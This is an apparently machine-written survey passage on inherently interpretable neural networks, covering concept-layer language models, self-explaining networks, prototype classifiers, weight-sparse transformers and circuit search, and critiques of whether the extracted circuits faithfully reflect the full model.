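The model scores "aspirin" higher than "ibuprofen", and concepts account for 3.5 of the 4.0 points for "aspirin", or 88%. But the known concepts, such as "pain relief", add equally to both scores, and the discovered ones add slightly more to "ibuprofen", so "aspirin" scores higher only because of the residual. Removing the residual has a small effect in the tests Guide Labs used, which suggests that such cases are uncommon there. But this doesn't show that the company could have trained an equally good model without a residual, because the model may need it to learn well.

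The concept scores could also leak, meaning that they carry information beyond their concepts. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its known concepts well, with a ranking score of 0.962, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the scores contain their concepts, as they do in ordinary concept bottlenecks, but it doesn't rule out leakage. On Shapes3D, every model that Almudévar and colleagues tested predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, yet most leaked. A "medical advice" score could similarly carry information about the writer's age or nationality, and its contribution to the next token would still be labeled "medical advice".

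A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises a related objection. Its author worries that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. As stated, this is probably too strong, because the scores feed directly into the sum that determines the next token, so changing a score changes the output. More plausibly, a score affects the output for reasons its name doesn't convey. The author presents no experiment and asks interpretability researchers to investigate.

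Outsiders can do part of that work, because Guide Labs published the model's weights and the code for running it. Anyone can change a concept's score and check whether the text changes as the concept's name suggests. Outsiders could also adapt the test of Almudévar and colleagues by choosing a property that isn't on the list of known concepts and measuring how much the known concepts' scores reveal about it. But the release doesn't include the training code, so it is hard for them to train the same model without concepts and compare the two.

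Such a comparison would be the best way to measure how much the concepts reduce performance. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B has a higher average score than the similarly sized LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, though it was trained with less computing power. Its results are also within range of models trained with two to ten times as much. This shows that a language model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable. But LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B date from 2023, and training data and methods have improved a lot since then. Those improvements could hide a substantial loss in performance from the concepts.

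## Learning interpretable features without concept labels

Guide Labs let training determine the meaning of about 100,000 of Steerling-8B's concepts. Other researchers let training determine the content of every feature and constrain only its form. For example, they may require each feature to match part of a training image, or to connect to only a few others. Nobody has to label concepts, and the model can learn useful features that people would not have thought to list. But a feature can have the required form and still mean nothing to people.

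### Self-explaining networks

A linear formula is fairly easy to follow, partly because its weights are fixed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep this form while giving the model the flexibility of a neural network. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

One network computes a short list of concept scores, h, from the input x. Another computes the weights, θ, which can differ between inputs. The scores and weights together are the explanation.

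Suppose a SENN classifies a handwritten digit using two learned concepts. One responds to diagonal strokes and scores 0.9, and the other responds to the curved base of a 2 and scores 0.1. Their weights for "7" are 3 and −2, so the total is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. Their weights for "2" are 1 and 3, so the total is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The model answers "7", mainly because of the diagonal stroke.

The network that computes the weights receives the whole image, so it could work out the answer by itself and put it into the weights, whatever the concept scores are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a penalty:

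‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) is how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and J(x) is how the concept scores change. The penalty is zero if the output changes exactly as it would with fixed weights. For example, suppose there is one concept, h(x) = x, with weight θ(x) = x, so the output is x². At x = 3 the weight in the explanation is 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, so the penalty is 3.

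Two more terms shape the concepts, as in FLINT. One trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the scores, and the other encourages each input to activate only a few concepts. Unlike FLINT's explainer, a SENN computes the prediction itself.

In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiment with handwritten digits, the training images that scored highest on one concept suggested diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. The top images for another concept suggested stylised 2s. But the training does not guarantee that the top images for a concept share something a person would recognise.

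### Prototype networks

The prototype networks that Rudin cites link each feature to part of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, which needs only class labels for training.

ProtoPNet's ordinary layers turn an image into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. A *prototype* is another list of the same length. The network compares the prototype with all 49 cells and keeps the smallest squared distance, d². It then computes

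similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

Training adds two terms to the usual classification loss, one that pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own class and one that pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. The program also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, so that people can look at it.

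*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a bird that the network identifies as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow in the training images. With invented distances and only one alternative species, the calculation could look like this:

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.2 | log 6 = 1.79 |
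| Wing bars of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.5 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| Head of the other species | 1 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Wing of the other species | 2 | log 1.5 = 0.41 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are 2.89 and 1.10. The network then gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 86%.

### When people don't see the resemblance

This explanation is useful only if the patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and often they don't. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people judge whether prototypes resembled the patches that networks had matched with them. Some pairs that were very close by the network's measure looked very different to people. One likely reason is that the numbers for a grid cell can depend on pixels well outside it, so the displayed patch may not contain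 everything the network compared.

Even when two patches look alike, a person may not know which resemblance matters. A match between two red wings could depend on their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a post hoc method to explain the prototypes, even though the network was supposed to be interpretable by design.

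Other prototypes don't resemble anything in particular. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to guess a class of photographs from its prototypes alone. They did poorly with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, because many of its prototypes were hard to identify. The study was small, but the classes were familiar, so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the result.

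People can repair some prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a user who thinks a prototype mixes two things sorts its patches into two groups, and the method replaces that prototype with two new ones. This takes less work than labelling every image, but it brings back some of the human judgement these methods were meant to avoid.

### Training with very few connections

In SENN and ProtoPNet, ordinary layers still compute the features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make every step of the computation easier to follow by training small language models in which almost all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

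Language models are usually *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of text, and each layer in turn reads from the list and adds to it. Researchers call the positions in this list *residual channels*. Attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons in the layers between them process each token separately.

In an ordinary *dense* transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of channels and often responds to several unrelated things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes new models built on the bet that networks with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections each, will be less tangled. If a neuron can read from only a few channels, spreading one concept over hundreds of them is impractical.

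After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

- The weights are 0.50, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the program changes them to 0.50, −0.03, 0 and 0.
- The next training step changes them to 0.49, −0.01, 0.02 and 0. The program now keeps the first and third, so they become 0.49, 0, 0.02 and 0.

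The third weight became nonzero again because training continues to update weights that are currently zero. This allows training to search for a good set of connections instead of fixing them at the start. The model starts dense and gradually becomes sparse, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the computation.

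### From a model to a circuit

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read one by one, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts responsible for particular behaviours. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them with different syntax.

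For each task, the team searched for the smallest *circuit* that could do it. The *nodes* of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights between nodes.

The search gives each node a switch. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. Training adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token.

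The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and does the task almost perfectly. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head moves this information to the end of the string. An attention head multiplies a *query* from the current token by a *key* from each earlier token to decide how much of each token's *value* to copy. Here the query is constant, the key comes from the first neuron and the value comes from the second. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type.
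3. A positive result makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative result makes it predict a single one.

Suppose query times key is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens. The head gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark, so the two are easy to tell apart.

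A programmer might well have written the same procedure. The account is complete for this task, but it doesn't cover everything the circuit's parts do. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### Size, sufficiency and necessity

The team compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss.

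A circuit is *sufficient* if it can still do the task when everything else is switched off. The search guarantees this on the task it was trained for by rejecting any circuit that misses the target loss. A circuit is *necessary* if the model fails when only the circuit is switched off. Gao and colleagues tested necessity separately and found that removing the few nodes in the circuits severely damaged performance.

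People may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small, so the team chose three that looked simple and studied them by hand for about a day each. They could fully explain the circuit that closes strings but only part of the one that tracks variables.

The third circuit provided the best evidence that such explanations describe the model. Its task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. According to the team's explanation, the model computes the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets and checks whether it is above a threshold, rather than counting brackets.

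Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has a share of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens has a share of 0.1, so the model correctly closes one. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens and still has 2 opening brackets, its share falls to 0.1, and the model would be expected to close only one by mistake.

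The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also made the opposite mistake when the team put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. These are strong tests because they used the whole model and inputs unlike those in the task. Dense models of similar ability also made the first mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

The share of brackets is easy to understand, but it is a shortcut that works on short lists. Sparse training rewards good predictions made with few connections, and a shortcut may well need fewer connections than the correct rule. But people have a better chance of finding the shortcut in a sparse model.

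### Whether the circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that the search can produce circuits that misrepresent the model:

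- **Circuits for nonsense.** Drori searched for a circuit that follows a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The model had no reason to learn this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.
- **Missing steps.** To choose a pronoun, the full model used an attention head that focused on the person's name. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. It still worked because the remaining values were close to zero for every word except names.
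- **Nodes with new roles.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name also worked. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

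This cheating is possible because the search has access to the right answers and can choose which parts to switch off. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, so when most nodes are off, the rescaling amplifies the few that remain. Preventing this made the circuits much larger. With one model, it also made them behave more like the full model on new sentences, but with another it made them behave less like it.

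These results don't refute the original paper. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, a circuit for matching pronouns needed about 100 nodes. Drori also blames the circuit search rather than sparse training. The successful predictions about brackets are still good evidence for that circuit, because the team tested them on the full model.

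Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test. If a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text should make no difference, but this was much harder to achieve than making no difference when the average is used instead. A reply to Drori's post suggests another remedy, which is to let an opponent choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit has to work whatever the others are doing. The opponent would play much the same role as Morgana in the Merlin-Arthur method.

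### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally processes.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and wrote short Python functions to describe them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function was true:

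recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0002, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the recovery is 10%. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. The function must also be true for no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that cover almost everything.

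The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which learned from the same stories. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had reliable descriptions.

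The descriptions can also be more precise than those of whole neurons. One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers, but several of its nine nonzero input weights mattered only for numbers with a particular count of digits.

But most of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the functions couldn't express, because they depended on nearby tokens and not on meaning. Even a reliable description specifies only when a weight matters, so people still need to find out what the weight does.

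### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered zeros save them little work. The team think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the team could not scale interpretable models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

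Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train an ordinary model and remove most of its weights afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on vision transformers, comparing circuits that matched each model's own decisions equally well and limiting the rescaling that Drori had found. In the dense model, the circuit for recognising one class of image contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. In models with 70% or 90% of the weights removed, the circuits were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. These models were much less sparse than OpenAI's and processed images instead of code, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that removing weights after training isn't enough to make circuits smaller, and that a model may have to learn with few connections for sparsity to help.

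Researchers can also limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect the output for any token. An automated test measured how well descriptions of neurons predict when they are active. On average, 100 of the model's neurons scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would score 50%.

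Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the same loss required layers only about 2.3 times as wide, which is encouraging for larger models. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons. But each circuit explains a single prediction, whereas OpenAI's have to work for a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues also set all neurons outside the circuit to zero, so Drori's concerns may apply here too.

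We can also use a model with known units to check whether dictionaries find the features the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues trained two kinds of dictionary on their model and compared them with its neurons, using a similarity score in which 1 is a perfect match. A dictionary trained to reconstruct a layer's output scored 0.465. One trained to predict the output from the layer's input did clearly better, at 0.709, but was still far from a perfect match.

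### A sparse model as an explainer

Sparse models might still serve as explainers even if they take too much compute to use as predictors. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team says that having to train a new model is a downside, which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. The team would rather understand the dense models that people already use.

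Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected them with *bridges*, placed before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but the largest results to zero.

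Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- the sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting the next token
- the error of the translations in both directions
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts in the dense model, crosses one bridge and finishes in the sparse model
- the same difference for a hybrid that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one

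This method combines the two approaches to interpretability. The dense model still makes the predictions and loses no accuracy. The sparse model is a separate explainer, and its training encourages features that people can understand. Unlike an ordinary surrogate, it also has to match the dense model's activations at every layer.

To test the connection, the team changed a feature in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one. Changing the mark from double to single lowers the channel's value by 2. If the decoder connects this channel to three of the dense model's activations with weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, the change adds −0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 to them.

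When the team did this for a string that opened with a double quote, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single quote. In a second experiment, they changed a feature that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon, although the effect was weaker.

These results are preliminary. They cover two tasks, a dense model with only four layers, and features the team picked by hand. They show that the dense model represents something like the type of quotation mark and that changing this affects its output, but not that it computes the type with the same neurons and attention head as the sparse model. The sparse model also learns directly from text, so the two could make the same predictions for different reasons. The hybrids test only one switch between models at a time.

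*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows how large such differences can be. It further trains a dense model to make its attention sparse. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. That is acceptable if people will use the new model, since the method did not aim to preserve the old circuits, but an explanation of the new model could be wrong about the old one.

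*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original model by starting from its weights. It approximates each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. People can then search for circuits among these units without training a new model.

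When the team replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, small errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values further lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch reached 3.45 but needed more than 100 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing that sparse model's circuits did almost no harm or even helped, so those circuits failed the test of necessity. The new method's circuits passed on all four tasks. However, this comparison is a weak test of OpenAI's approach, because only about 68% of the weights in the sparse model trained from scratch were zero, compared with about 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models.

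The further training also makes the explanation less reliable. It trained the replacement to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the replacement may have become less like GPT-2. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem when they replaced only one matrix, which needed no further training. This worked even in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but a circuit found in one matrix explains only a small part of what such a model does.
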